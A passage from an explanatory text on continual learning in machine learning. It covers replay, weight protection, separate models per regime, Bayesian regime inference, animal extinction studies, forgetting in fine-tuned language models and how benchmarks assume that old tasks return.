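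Every reset also involves a guess about whether past conditions will return. Suppose one unit in the café's forecasting network responds only to student orders. It stops firing in July, and after 500 updates its score in continual backpropagation is below 1% of what it was. The algorithm will then treat it as one of the least useful units, just like a unit that can never fire again. At the rate in the photograph experiment, the algorithm would replace about 100 of the layer's 512 units during 20,000 updates over the summer, possibly including this one. Farias and Jozefiak's method has the same problem, because it has to judge from a finite period of inactivity whether a unit has stopped firing for good.

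## Methods that keep the past: replay, protected weights and separate models

If the café's students return in October, the forecasting network will need the unit that responds to their orders. Three families of methods are designed to preserve such knowledge. Replay continues to train the network on stored examples. Weight protection limits changes to the weights that earlier tasks rely on. The third family uses a separate model for each regime. All three have drawbacks, which apply even if the students never return.

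### Replay

Replay resembles a process that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed for the brain in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. To explain why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares old ones, they proposed that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and then reinstates them many times, so that the neocortex can learn slowly from a mixture of new and old. Their evidence included artificial neural networks, which discovered the structure in a body of experience if they learned each item gradually, interleaved with the others.

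Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, describe a common form of replay.

1. Take the newest example from the stream.
2. Draw a few examples at random from a memory of fixed size M, and train on them together with the new one.
3. Store the new example if there is room. Otherwise, store the Nth example with probability M/N, in place of a randomly chosen old one.

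Step 3 is reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory, so training approximates i.i.d. training on the whole past. Replay therefore prepares the network for a future in which every past example is equally likely to recur.

Riemer and colleagues also define when learning one example helps or harms performance on another. The gradient of an example's loss shows how each weight affects the error on that example. A training step on one example also reduces the error on the other if their gradients point in broadly the same direction, and increases it if they point in opposite directions. Rules A and B give the same input opposite labels, so its gradients under the two rules are exactly opposed.

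Suppose a learner trains on three stored examples with every new one and fits this mixture fully. On day 101, nearly all the stored examples follow rule A, and examples of A remain the majority of the mixture until day 150, when a third of the memory follows rule B. The learner therefore errs 95% of the time for 50 days and makes about 450 more errors than one that switches to B at once. If A returns on day 201, half the memory follows A, so the learner can go back to it on the same day. But a learner without replay would also need only a few examples to relearn such a simple rule, so replay causes far more errors here than it prevents.

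*A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) traces this problem to how continual learning methods select experience. They judge relevance by the current input, but which experience is relevant may depend on the rule currently in force.

*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm from outdated examples. The networks learned ten classes of small photographs, two classes at a time. At one or two points, the classes learned so far came back with their images scrambled by a fixed transformation. The labels stayed the same, so the contradiction was milder than the one between rules A and B. The table gives the final accuracy of ordinary replay.

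| Images in memory | No change | Two changes | Two changes, memory refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4% | 29.3% | 49.3% |
| 5,000 | 66.2% | 36.1% | 65.3% |

The larger memory lost 30 percentage points and the smaller one only 5, but the larger one still gave better results. With another version of replay, on images of clothing, the smaller memory did better, with 63.1% accuracy after two changes compared with 58.5% for the larger one.

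The last column shows Ashrafee and colleagues' remedy. For each class that reappears, a detector compares how uncertain a fixed network is about the stored images and about the new ones. If the difference is large enough, the learner replaces the stored images of that class with new ones. This worked about as well as retraining on all the new data and needed far fewer labels. But the method treats the change as permanent, so if the original images came back, the learner would have no stored examples of them. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge that replacing every stored image of a class may discard some that are still relevant.

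### Protected weights

Elastic weight consolidation keeps no examples. Kirkpatrick and others introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), inspired by the way synapses in the brain become less changeable once they are vital to a learned task. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, it minimises the following loss, here in nearly the notation of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020):

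L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², summed over all weights i.

- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on task B when the network has weights θ.
- θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of task A. The squared difference acts like a spring that pulls the weight back to this value.
- Fᵢ, the Fisher information, sets the stiffness of each spring. It measures how sharply the network's predictions on task A depend on weight i. To estimate it, one averages the squared gradient of the log-likelihood over examples from task A. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 200 images were enough.
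- λ sets the stiffness of all the springs together.

The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. What the network learned from task A serves as the prior for task B. The exact prior is too complicated to compute, so the method replaces it with a bell curve centred on θ*. The penalty is quadratic because the logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic.

This works well if some of the weight settings that solve task A also solve task B, because the springs then guide the network towards a shared solution. *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the best settings for each task as a set. If the sets for all tasks share a setting, a learner can in principle reach it and forget nothing. Otherwise, as with rules A and B, learning without forgetting is impossible.

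A model with a single weight w shows what the penalty does in that case. The model assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) to a label agreeing with rule A. The best value of w is 2.94 under rule A and −2.94 under rule B, and F is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. If L_B is the average loss per example, the penalty and the new data balance at w = 0 when λ is about 3.2. With a smaller λ the model ends up following rule B, and with a larger λ it keeps following rule A. Either way, it is wrong 95% of the time under the other rule.

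Under the Bayesian argument, λ equals the number of examples from A divided by the number from B. With 1,000 examples from A, the model would keep predicting according to A until it had seen about 310 examples from B, which takes 31 days. If A never returns, the errors made during those 31 days bring no benefit.

Learning a third task requires a penalty that protects the second as well as the first, and each added penalty leaves fewer weights free to change. As *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out, the original paper derived the penalty only for two tasks, and a later critic questioned its use for more. The method also needs a signal that task A has ended, so that it can record θ* and F.

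### Separate models

If each regime has its own model, training a model on rule B cannot damage the model for rule A. However, storing the models takes memory, and the learner makes errors when it picks the wrong one. Mixing past posteriors solves part of the selection problem by keeping some weight on models that did well before, but it needs a list of models from the start.

In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the list as the stream arrives. They use a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained to predict a table row's label from other labelled rows in its input. Its weights never change, so a "model" of a regime is a stored set of up to 1,000 labelled rows.

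1. Cut the stream when the recent error rate is clearly above the earlier one, or after about 500 rows without a detected change.
2. Test each finished segment against the stored sets. If the best stored set causes at most 2 percentage points more errors on the segment than the segment's own rows do, merge the two. Otherwise store the segment as a new set. Keep at most 12 sets and delete the one that has gone unused the longest.
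3. Give each stored set, and several windows of recent rows, a weight that depends on how well it predicted the latest batch of 100 rows.
4. Mix the result with the prediction from a plain window of recent rows, to limit the damage if the stored sets mislead.

Step 2 uses the looser standard, under which a regime has returned if an old predictor is still good enough for it.

Wu and colleagues also derive what recall is worth. Suppose a regime returns for J batches of B rows. Let s be the accuracy with its stored rows and a(n) the accuracy after relearning from n new rows. If each stored set contains only one regime and the better option is clearly ahead on each batch, the average gain in accuracy is

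(1/J) Σ max(0, s − a(jB)), summed over j from 1 to J − 1,

apart from a term for the first batch. For example, suppose s is 95% and relearning reaches 60% after one batch, 80% after two, 90% after three and 95% after four. Recall then gains 11 percentage points on average if the regime lasts 5 batches, but less than 3 if it lasts 20. If one batch is enough to relearn the rule, recall gains almost nothing.

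The experimental results were consistent with this. On artificial streams with recurring rules of varying difficulty, the method averaged 86.5% accuracy, against 84.3% for a learner that emptied its memory at each detected change and 62.4% for a plain window. Its advantage over the learner that emptied its memory reached 8.5 points for the hardest rules in the shortest regimes, but was only 0.1 points on standard artificial streams whose rules took about 200 rows to learn.

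On 29 real streams, the method beat the plain window on 24, but by only 0.6 points on average. One of the largest gains, 4.7 points, came on a stream with a daily cycle. The method took about five times as long per batch as the plain window. Tripling the window's length only doubled the time, and the longer window beat a version of the method on 21 of the 29 streams. The method's average was still slightly higher because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes.

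A stored set is useful only if all its rows follow the same rule. In one test, Wu and colleagues moved the rule changes 200 rows away from the cuts between segments, so that many stored sets mixed two rules. Keeping stored sets had scored an average of 3.1 points higher than emptying the memory, but after this change it scored 3.7 points lower.

### Recognising a regime with Bayes' rule

A learner can calculate the probability that an old regime has returned, rather than compare recent errors. A hidden Markov model does this for a fixed list of regimes. It treats the regime as a hidden state and assumes that each possible switch from one regime to another has a fixed probability.

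Suppose a learner is certain on day 200 that rule B holds, and puts a 1% chance on a switch to A overnight. The first label on day 201 agrees with A, which happens 95% of the time under A and 5% under B. The probability of A is now

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16.

A second agreement raises it to 0.79 and a third to 0.99. After three labels, the learner gives the next label a 94% chance of agreeing with A. The run-length algorithm needed 18 agreements in a row to reach 95%.

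However, this model cannot recognise a third rule. Adding a Chinese restaurant process lets it do so. In this process, each customer who enters a restaurant joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to a constant α. Here each day is a customer and each regime is a table. After n days, a regime that has held on nₖ of them has prior probability nₖ/(n + α) for the next day, and a new regime has prior probability α/(n + α).

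Let α be 1. On day 201, A and B each have a prior probability of 100/201, and a new regime has 1/201. Suppose nine of the day's ten labels agree with A. The probability of those labels is 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 0.032, under A, and about 2 in a trillion under B. If the learner treats every rate of agreement between 0 and 1 as equally likely under a new regime, the average probability is 1/110, or 0.009. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the third column of the table. The last column gives the result if only five labels agree.

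| Hypothesis for day 201 | Prior | After 9 of 10 agreements with A | After 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has returned | 49.75% | 99.7% | 5.9% |
| B continues | 49.75% | nearly 0 | 5.9% |
| A new regime | 0.5% | 0.3% | 88.2% |

The new regime can fit any data moderately well, while an old regime fits its own kind of data much better. The larger α is, the less evidence the learner needs before it starts a new model.

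The plain process does not take into account the order of the days, so it gives A and B equal probability on day 201 even though B was the regime on day 200. Other versions combine it with a hidden Markov model, so that the current regime tends to persist.

Under the Chinese restaurant process, A is certain to return eventually, because its chance of returning falls so slowly. If B lasts until day 5,000, the chance that A returns the next day is still 100/5,001, or 2%, about a hundred times the figure for the earlier learner that considered every return hazard equally likely. A's return is also certain under the hidden Markov model, as long as the chance of leaving B is above zero. The run-length algorithm instead assumes that no regime ever returns. A learner can use data to judge whether a change is permanent only if its prior allows both possibilities, for example a prior under which regimes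 can return but can also retire for good.

### Regimes in reinforcement learning

Nagabandi, Finn and Levine trained a network to predict the effects of an agent's movements in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2019). The agent used a Chinese restaurant process to keep a separate copy of the network's weights for each regime it inferred, and added a copy when no existing one fit recent experience well enough. New copies started from weights trained in advance to adapt quickly. The tests used simulated legged robots that met new slopes or lost the use of a motor or a leg.

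Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, replaced the list of regimes with a few continuous hidden variables, z. These determine how the world works during an episode, and they change between episodes with probabilities that depend only on their previous values. The agent trains several networks together.

1. One network estimates z from a finished episode.
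2. A second uses z to reconstruct the episode's outcomes and rewards, which forces z to capture what changed.
3. A third, with a memory of its own, predicts the next z from the earlier ones.
4. The policy, which chooses the actions, receives the predicted z as an input.

The agent can therefore prepare for a change before it happens, whereas a detector can only react to one. In simulations, it did substantially better than methods that did not model the changes. It also trains on stored episodes, so if z returns to an old value, the policy has already been trained for it. If z keeps moving to values the agent has never met, that training may not help. The method lets z change but still assumes that the probabilities governing it stay the same.

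Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, argue that inferred regimes are brittle when conditions change smoothly. On one such series, slightly increasing a detector's sensitivity produced 34 change points, none of which marked a sensible boundary. Their agent does not use regimes. It stores past experience and improves its policy for current conditions while keeping its choices in clearly different past conditions almost unchanged. This resembles weight protection, but it protects the network's outputs and lets the weights change.

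Hamadanian and colleagues' simplest example is a grid of nine squares in which a trap in the centre is sometimes active. A standard agent learned the short path through the centre, then forgot it during 12,000 rounds of training with the trap active. When the trap was switched off again, the standard agent needed about 2,000 rounds to recover, while their agent recovered almost at once. But both agents could see whether the trap was active, so the two situations were different inputs and did not contradict each other. The method would still fail on rules A and B unless the input indicated which rule held.

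### Extinction in animals and people

Animals face the same problem in experiments on extinction. A rat hears a tone and then receives a shock, and after a few repetitions it freezes at the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock until the rat stops freezing. The fear often returns after a delay, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. It also returns if the experimenter trains the rat in one box, extinguishes the fear in a second box and then puts the rat back in the first, an effect called renewal. Both effects show that the rat kept the old association rather than overwriting it.

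Gershman, Blei and Niv explained renewal in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010) with a model in which the animal groups trials by hidden cause, using a Chinese restaurant process. The trials in the second box look different and have no shock, so the animal attributes them to a new cause and leaves what it learned about the old one intact. When the animal returns to the first box, the old cause is again the best explanation. Renewal is weaker or absent in very young rats and in rats with damage to the hippocampus, and limiting the model's ability to infer new causes reproduces this.

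This account predicts that extinction works better when the change is too gradual to suggest a new cause. In 2013, Gershman, Niv and others tested this on rats. During extinction, one group still received a few shocks, at longer and longer intervals. A second group received the same number of shocks at shorter and shorter intervals, and a third received none. Fear returned least in the first group, although the third had stopped receiving shocks sooner. The result fits the idea that the first group revised the old association, while the others stored a second one beside it.

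In *Contextual Inference Underlies the Learning of Sensorimotor Repertoires* (2021), Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert had volunteers reach for a target while holding the handle of a robot that pushed their hand sideways, and the volunteers learned to push back. The robot then pushed the other way just long enough to cancel the visible effect of the first training. In the final phase, it held the hand on a straight path and measured the sideways force the volunteers applied. They began to push against the original force again, although it was no longer there. In another version, two trials with the original force early in the final phase made this recovery stronger and longer-lasting.

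A single estimate that updates and fades at one fixed rate cannot explain this. In Heald and colleagues' model, people store a memory for each context and use Bayes' rule to infer which context they are in. Two trials are strong evidence that the first context has returned, just as three labels were for rule A. The experiments show that old motor memories can survive a reversal for the length of a laboratory session, but not that they last indefinitely.

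### Updating large models with less forgetting

A language model's past skills are likely to be useful again, because users keep asking the same kinds of question. Developers usually teach a model a new task by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Researchers call training on a model's own outputs "on-policy" training.

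In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task while barely changing its benchmark scores, but supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in two families of language models and attributed it to reinforcement learning's use of on-policy data.

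Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning moves a model less because it can reinforce only answers the model already has some chance of giving.

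The small network had to label each even handwritten digit with any even digit and each odd one with any odd digit, so many sets of answers were equally correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the correct answers closest to its original ones, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that on-policy training helps by keeping a model's answers close to its original ones, and that other methods could do the same.

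*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a penalty on this divergence greatly reduced the loss of general knowledge in supervised fine-tuning without slowing learning of the new task. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead replayed the model's own answers to old tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on a series of tasks lowered one model's scores on earlier tasks by 13.9 points on average. Replaying its own answers reduced that loss to 0.7 points with a replay budget of 10% and to 2.3 points with a budget of 1%. The 1% result was 46% better than well-tuned replay of the original examples.

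Yet ordinary fine-tuning may cause less forgetting than these comparisons imply. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out that researchers often choose training settings by the score on the new task alone. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new score by 1 point but preserved 9 more points of the old scores. They then chose settings for both new-task gains and retention, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with a leading on-policy method. On science questions, ordinary fine-tuning gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on the old ones, while the on-policy method gained 37.0 and lost 3.2.

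The on-policy method was clearly better on questions from the American bar exam. When old scores could fall by at most 3 points, it gained 18.5 points on these questions, while ordinary fine-tuning gained only 7.3. Joshi and colleagues therefore refute the view that learning without forgetting requires on-policy data, but their results also show that such data can help on some tasks. The results are consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding about distance, because a lower learning rate may also keep a model's answers closer to the original ones. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, which did not predict forgetting, but they did not report how far the answers moved from the original ones.

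### How curable is forgetting?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes the most optimistic position on catastrophic forgetting. According to the summary of his interview in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, the method that replaces a network's least useful units. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who named the big world hypothesis, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning.

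The published experiments with that method measured each network's performance only on its current task, so they do not establish this. The usefulness score might be extended to protect units in heavy use, but a unit used only for rule A would still score low while rule B holds.

In some tests with large models, careful settings, on-policy data and replay can each remove most of the forgetting. These results justify only limited optimism, because the tests mostly add a skill that is compatible with the old ones, such as using tools after learning to answer science questions. Training can then find a solution close to what the model already does. Joshi and colleagues also found that severe forgetting still occurred in a model twice as large when the settings were poor.

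When the new rule contradicts the old one, as B contradicts A, no close solution exists. The agent can then overcome forgetting only if it has extra memory and some indication of which rule applies, such as a calendar or a few recent labels.

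## What continual learning benchmarks assume about the return of old tasks

Researchers usually use a benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring, to compare methods that preserve old knowledge with methods that adapt to current data. The score combines a learner's results on several tasks, so someone has to decide how much each old task counts. That decision is in effect a forecast of how often the task will return.

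### How two scores reverse a ranking

Suppose two methods have learned five tasks, one after another. The first, a follower, has adapted fully to task 5 but lost much of its performance on the earlier tasks. The second, a keeper, has protected its performance on those tasks but learned task 5 less well.

| Method | Accuracy on task 5 | Accuracy on each of tasks 1 to 4 | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
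| Follower | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| Keeper | 85% | 80% | 81% |

The keeper's average accuracy is 18 percentage points higher than the follower's. While task 5 is still running, however, the follower is 10 points more accurate on the next batch of examples. Average accuracy is the right score if each task will supply a fifth of all future examples, but if task 5 lasts, they should be scored on the next batch. If the old tasks share the remaining examples equally, the follower is better whenever task 5 supplies more than 71% of future examples.

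Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, give general formulas for the two kinds of score. In slightly simplified notation, let cₜ be the task in force at step t, θₜ the learner's weights after that step, and ℓ(θ, c) the loss on task c with weights θ. Over T steps,

final loss = Σ ℓ(θ_T, cₜ)

cumulative loss = Σ ℓ(θₜ₋₁, cₜ).

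The final loss and the cumulative loss differ only in the subscript on θ. The final loss tests the last set of weights on every task, while the cumulative loss tests the weights the learner had at each step, just before it trained on that step's data. Lesort and colleagues recommend the final loss for models that developers freeze before release, and the cumulative loss for models that keep learning in use.

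The choice of measure matters even if old tasks are certain to return, because only the cumulative loss reflects relearning. Suppose the follower needs 20 examples to get from 55% back to 95% on an old task, while the keeper goes from 80% to 85% over the same 20. If each visit to a task lasts more than 70 examples, the follower makes fewer errors, although it forgets the task every time. The average accuracies, 63% for the follower and 81% for the keeper, would not show this.

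Tasks can also differ in how often they come up. Verwimp and colleagues describe a speech recogniser that engineers adapted to rare words, such as the names of a user's family, which made it much better at those words and slightly worse at all others. The rare words made up less than 1% of the total, so a 20-point gain on them would be cancelled out if accuracy on the other words fell by only 0.2 points. A benchmark that treated rare and ordinary words as two equal tasks would count the same update as a large success.

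### The standard design and its critics

Most experiments in the field follow one design, which Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022), in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, call the default scenario.

1. Take a labelled image collection and divide its classes into a few groups. Each group is a task.
2. Train the learner on one task at a time, with the examples within a task drawn i.i.d. The learner usually knows when a new task begins.
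3. Never show a finished task again.
4. Test the learner on the classes of all tasks.

The aim is to do as well as if all the tasks had arrived together. A learner could achieve this by storing everything and retraining, so most benchmarks limit what it may store. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers from four conferences in 2022 and 2023 and found that all but three limited the stored data, while more than half did not mention the amount of computation required. For the decision about rule A, this means that these papers treat storage as a major constraint and often don't count retraining as one.

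In this design, no task returns during training, but all of them return at once in the test, with equal weight. Lesort and colleagues call the assumption that tasks never return a non-backtracking chain. They argue that it "is rarely true in real scenarios" and that methods should therefore not exploit it.

Bagus and colleagues explain how a method could rely on the assumption that old classes do not reappear during later tasks. While a network is learning the second task, the method can impose an especially heavy penalty on any answer that belongs to the first, because none of the current images do. This raises its benchmark score but would hurt its performance in a stream where old classes reappear among new ones. A method may rely on the assumption even if its designers did not intend it to.

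Tuning can also use information about the future. Many researchers choose settings, such as the penalty strength in elastic weight consolidation, after seeing data from every task. A deployed learner would have to choose that strength before the later tasks arrived.

The default scenario also excludes contradictions between tasks, because the correct label for an image never changes. A reversal such as the one from rule A to rule B cannot occur, and one network can in principle solve all the tasks.

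Lesort and colleagues defend showing each task only once because it helps to establish which tasks a learner has forgotten. If a task came back during training, a good final score could reflect either memory or relearning. *CARVE* (2026), for example, trained a single policy on one family of problems (A), then on another (B), then on A again, and tested it on the same 100 cases from each family after every stage.

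| Stage | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 29 |
| After learning A | 80 | 15 |
| After learning B | 22 | 30 |
| After learning A again | 75 | 27 |

The middle test showed that the policy had lost 61 of the cases it used to solve and gained three others. Comparing only the 80 with the 75 would have suggested that it had forgotten almost nothing. Benchmark designers who want to isolate forgetting can therefore test a learner just before a task returns, without banning returns.

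Bagus and colleagues also defend the design as a controlled setting whose assumptions hold in many applications. They ask the field only to test methods in other settings as well, not to replace the design with something more natural.

### Streams in which tasks come back

Lesort and colleagues name OSAKA, which Caccia and others designed in 2020, as an exception to the no-return assumption. A learner first trains on a set of tasks and is then deployed on a stream where, without notice, those tasks can return and unfamiliar ones can appear. It is scored on cumulative accuracy. At each step the current task continues with a fixed probability α, so a task lasts 50 steps on average when α is 0.98. This is random switching again, and tuning a method for OSAKA in effect gives it a prior under which changes are rarely permanent.

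In 2023, Hemati and others proposed class-incremental learning with repetition, which keeps the image classes of the standard design but lets them reappear. Its generators turn one image collection into many streams, and the experimenter controls how often classes repeat. Hemati and others distinguish repetition, which the environment determines, from replay, which the learner can choose. In these streams, some classes appear much more often than others, so they designed a form of replay that corrects the imbalance. It did better than ordinary replay on two standard image collections.

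In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort and others trained ordinary networks, with no protection against forgetting, on long sequences in which each task contained only some of the classes and old classes returned occasionally. The networks still forgot classes between appearances, but their accuracy over all classes improved as the sequence went on. A short benchmark without repetition would show only the forgetting.

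### Why repetition helps

*How Catastrophic Can Catastrophic Forgetting Be in Linear Regression?* (Evron et al., 2022) analyses a simple case in which knowledge can build up in this way. A linear model learns several tasks in turn, training on each until it makes no errors. At least one setting of the weights solves all the tasks, and training on a task moves the weights to the nearest setting that solves it.

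With two weights and one example per task, the settings that solve a task form a line. The lines for two tasks cross at the shared solution. Suppose the weights start on the first line, at a distance of 1 from the crossing, and the lines meet at an angle φ. Each time the learner switches task, the weights move straight to the other line, and their distance from the crossing shrinks by a factor of cos φ. If the inputs have length 1, the squared error on the task it has just left is, after j switches,

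cos²ʲφ × sin²φ.

After one switch, this error is at most 0.25, reached when the lines meet at 45 degrees. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting because their lines almost coincide. Tasks whose lines meet at 90 degrees cause none, because learning one task leaves the error on the other unchanged. After 100 switches, the error is below 0.004 at any angle.

A learner can forget little and still be far from the shared solution. If the lines are one degree apart, the weights after 100 switches are still 98.5% as far from that solution as they were at the start, even though the error on the other task is only about 0.0003. Two contradictory tasks, such as rules A and B, would give parallel lines, so the weights would jump from one line to the other forever and repetition would not reduce the forgetting.

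For T tasks in a fixed cycle, a model with d weights and k rounds of training on a single task, Evron and others proved that average forgetting is at most

T² × min(1/√k, d/k),

with inputs and shared solution scaled to length 1 or less. In a random order the factor T² disappears, and the bound is roughly d/k. However, modern networks have so many weights that this says little. With a million weights and 10,000 rounds, d/k is 100, far above the largest possible error.

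Two papers from 2025 removed the dependence on d. In *Better Rates for Random Task Orderings in Continual Linear Models*, Evron, Levinstein and others proved a bound proportional to 1/k^(1/4), which is 0.1 in the same example, ignoring constants. In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, Levinstein and others then showed that a learner can reach the best possible rate, 1/k, if a penalty that grows stronger over time holds its weights near their previous values.

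The first of these papers also covers tasks that arrive in random order and never repeat. Forgetting still tends to zero as the number of tasks grows, so random order can be enough to prevent lasting forgetting. When the order is random, the tasks already seen and those still to come are both samples from the same collection, which is close to assuming that whole tasks are i.i.d. A permanent change breaks this assumption because the tasks after the change are not a random sample of all the tasks.

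### Networks that recover in advance

The theory gives better guarantees for random orders than for cycles, but a large network can benefit from a fixed cycle. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten training steps on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order and measured the loss on every article throughout.

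On the first pass, the model learned article 1 and then gradually forgot it while training on the others. On the second pass, its loss on article 1 rose until about article 60 and then began to fall. By the time article 1 returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. It trained on one article at a time, so no single input showed their order. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles on every pass, the loss kept rising until article 1 returned.

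They call this anticipatory recovery. It was much stronger in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and it grew with size up to 2.8 billion, the largest they tested. It also appeared in untrained language models, though more weakly, and in some image classifiers. It still occurred with cycles of 200 articles and with some words masked at random on each pass, although the masking weakened it.

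Yang and colleagues then scored each model on the article it was about to train on. From the second pass on, the billion-parameter model's average loss was 1.03 when the articles came in a fixed order and 1.51 when they were shuffled. The fixed order gave a lower loss at all four model sizes compared. Every article came back once per pass in both conditions, so the gain came from the order. This does not contradict the theory of linear models, because Evron and others bounded forgetting over all tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the loss on the next one. Also, a larger upper bound for cycles does not prove that cycles are worse.

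The most likely explanation is that the network comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways. Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small model with two parts. The slow part represents each article as a point, and the fast part adjusts fully to the current article. When the next article arrives, the fast part is still set for the previous one, so the slow part moves the new article's point a little towards the previous one's. Over many passes, the points form a circle in the order of the articles. As the fast part moves round the circle, it approaches article 1 before article 1 arrives.

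The word "anticipatory" may suggest too much, because training on an article helped with the one before it almost as much as with the one after it. This indicates similarity between neighbours rather than prediction of what comes next. The recovery happens before article 1 reappears, so it would have happened even if the sequence had stopped there and article 1 had never returned. There was no recovery on the first pass, the only stage at which the model had a record like the one on day 200, with no completed cycle in it. The experiment used the same articles for training and testing, so it measured memory for particular texts, not skill on new ones.

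### Data in the order in which they arose

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when old tasks would return. Other benchmarks use real data in chronological order. In 2021, Cai, Sener and Koltun assembled 39 million photographs taken over about nine years and trained networks to predict where each was taken. They tested a network on each new batch before training it on that batch.

A learner can do well on this score by repeating recent answers, because photographs that arrive together often come from the same place. Hammoud and others showed in 2023 that even a classifier that never looks at the images can score highly this way. They proposed testing on photographs from slightly further in the future, after the run from one place has ended.

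The largest benchmark of this kind for language models is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025). It divides Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024, with 2.9 trillion tokens available for training. A model trains on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on each later month in turn. The main experiments trained models with 3 billion parameters on 220 or 440 billion tokens in total. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months, to avoid tuning in hindsight.

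They compared several learning-rate schedules, two penalties on change (one was elastic weight consolidation) and replay. Each replay method mixed old and new text in different proportions, a choice that again amounts to a forecast. One gave every month seen so far an equal share, so by the end the current month supplied less than 1% of the training text. Another always gave half to the current month and divided the rest equally among the earlier ones.

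Training only on new text with the simplest learning-rate schedule gave good results on the current month but much worse ones on pages from a few years earlier. Neither the penalties nor better schedules prevented enough of this forgetting. Giving every month an equal share of the training text reduced forgetting but worsened performance on the current month. The best compromise combined a fixed share of replay with a learning rate that peaked lower each month. It nearly matched seven models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, about one every two years. Those models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, while the continual one used 440 billion, so training them took 2.6 times as much computation.

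The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Replaying old web pages helped on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, an established library for numerical computing. It hurt on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on the documentation of PyTorch, a faster-changing library for neural networks. Old text about mathematics stays useful for longer than old text about PyTorch, so a single forecast for the whole web is too coarse.

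Li and colleagues evaluate every model on every month and arrange the results in a grid with one row per training month and one column per test month. Such a grid is more useful than an average because readers can weight the months by their own forecast.

Gradual drift may also cause less forgetting than a series of separate tasks. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested systems that look for defects in images of industrial products. One of them, PatchCore, had forgetting scores of 0.023 and 0.038 on two benchmarks with separate tasks. When the colour or sharpness of the images drifted instead, its scores were −0.043 and −0.022, so training on later images improved its results on earlier ones. The comparison is imperfect because the drifting images came from a different collection. *InCLAD* (2026), another benchmark of industrial defect detection, found that results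 depended on the structure of the task stream as well as on the detector, so a ranking of detectors from one order of tasks may not hold in another.

Recommendation systems face drift every day because both the catalogue and people's tastes change. *KuaiRecV2* (Wang, 2026) provides 30 days of records from the video service Kuaishou, covering about a million items or more and a changing pool of videos. It responds to a common complaint that methods which do well on stored data often disappoint once they serve real users. The records span four weekly cycles, but they cover too short a period to test whether a method would recognise a taste that returns every winter.

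An average score can hide slow adaptation, even over a long record. If a reader's taste changes once in 1,000 ratings and a model needs 50 ratings to detect the change, the model is out of date for only 5% of the record. *A Benchmark Suite for Online Learning of Non-Stationary User Preferences* (Bunescu, 2026) therefore scores change detection separately from rating prediction. The suite combines artificial readers with records from a large collection of book recommendations. Among eight learning algorithms, those that predicted ratings well did not necessarily track preferences well. Some artificial readers replace their old interests, while others only add new ones. Both kinds start by choosing something new, so a model that then forgets the old interest is right only about the first kind.

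### A factory where the old tasks remain

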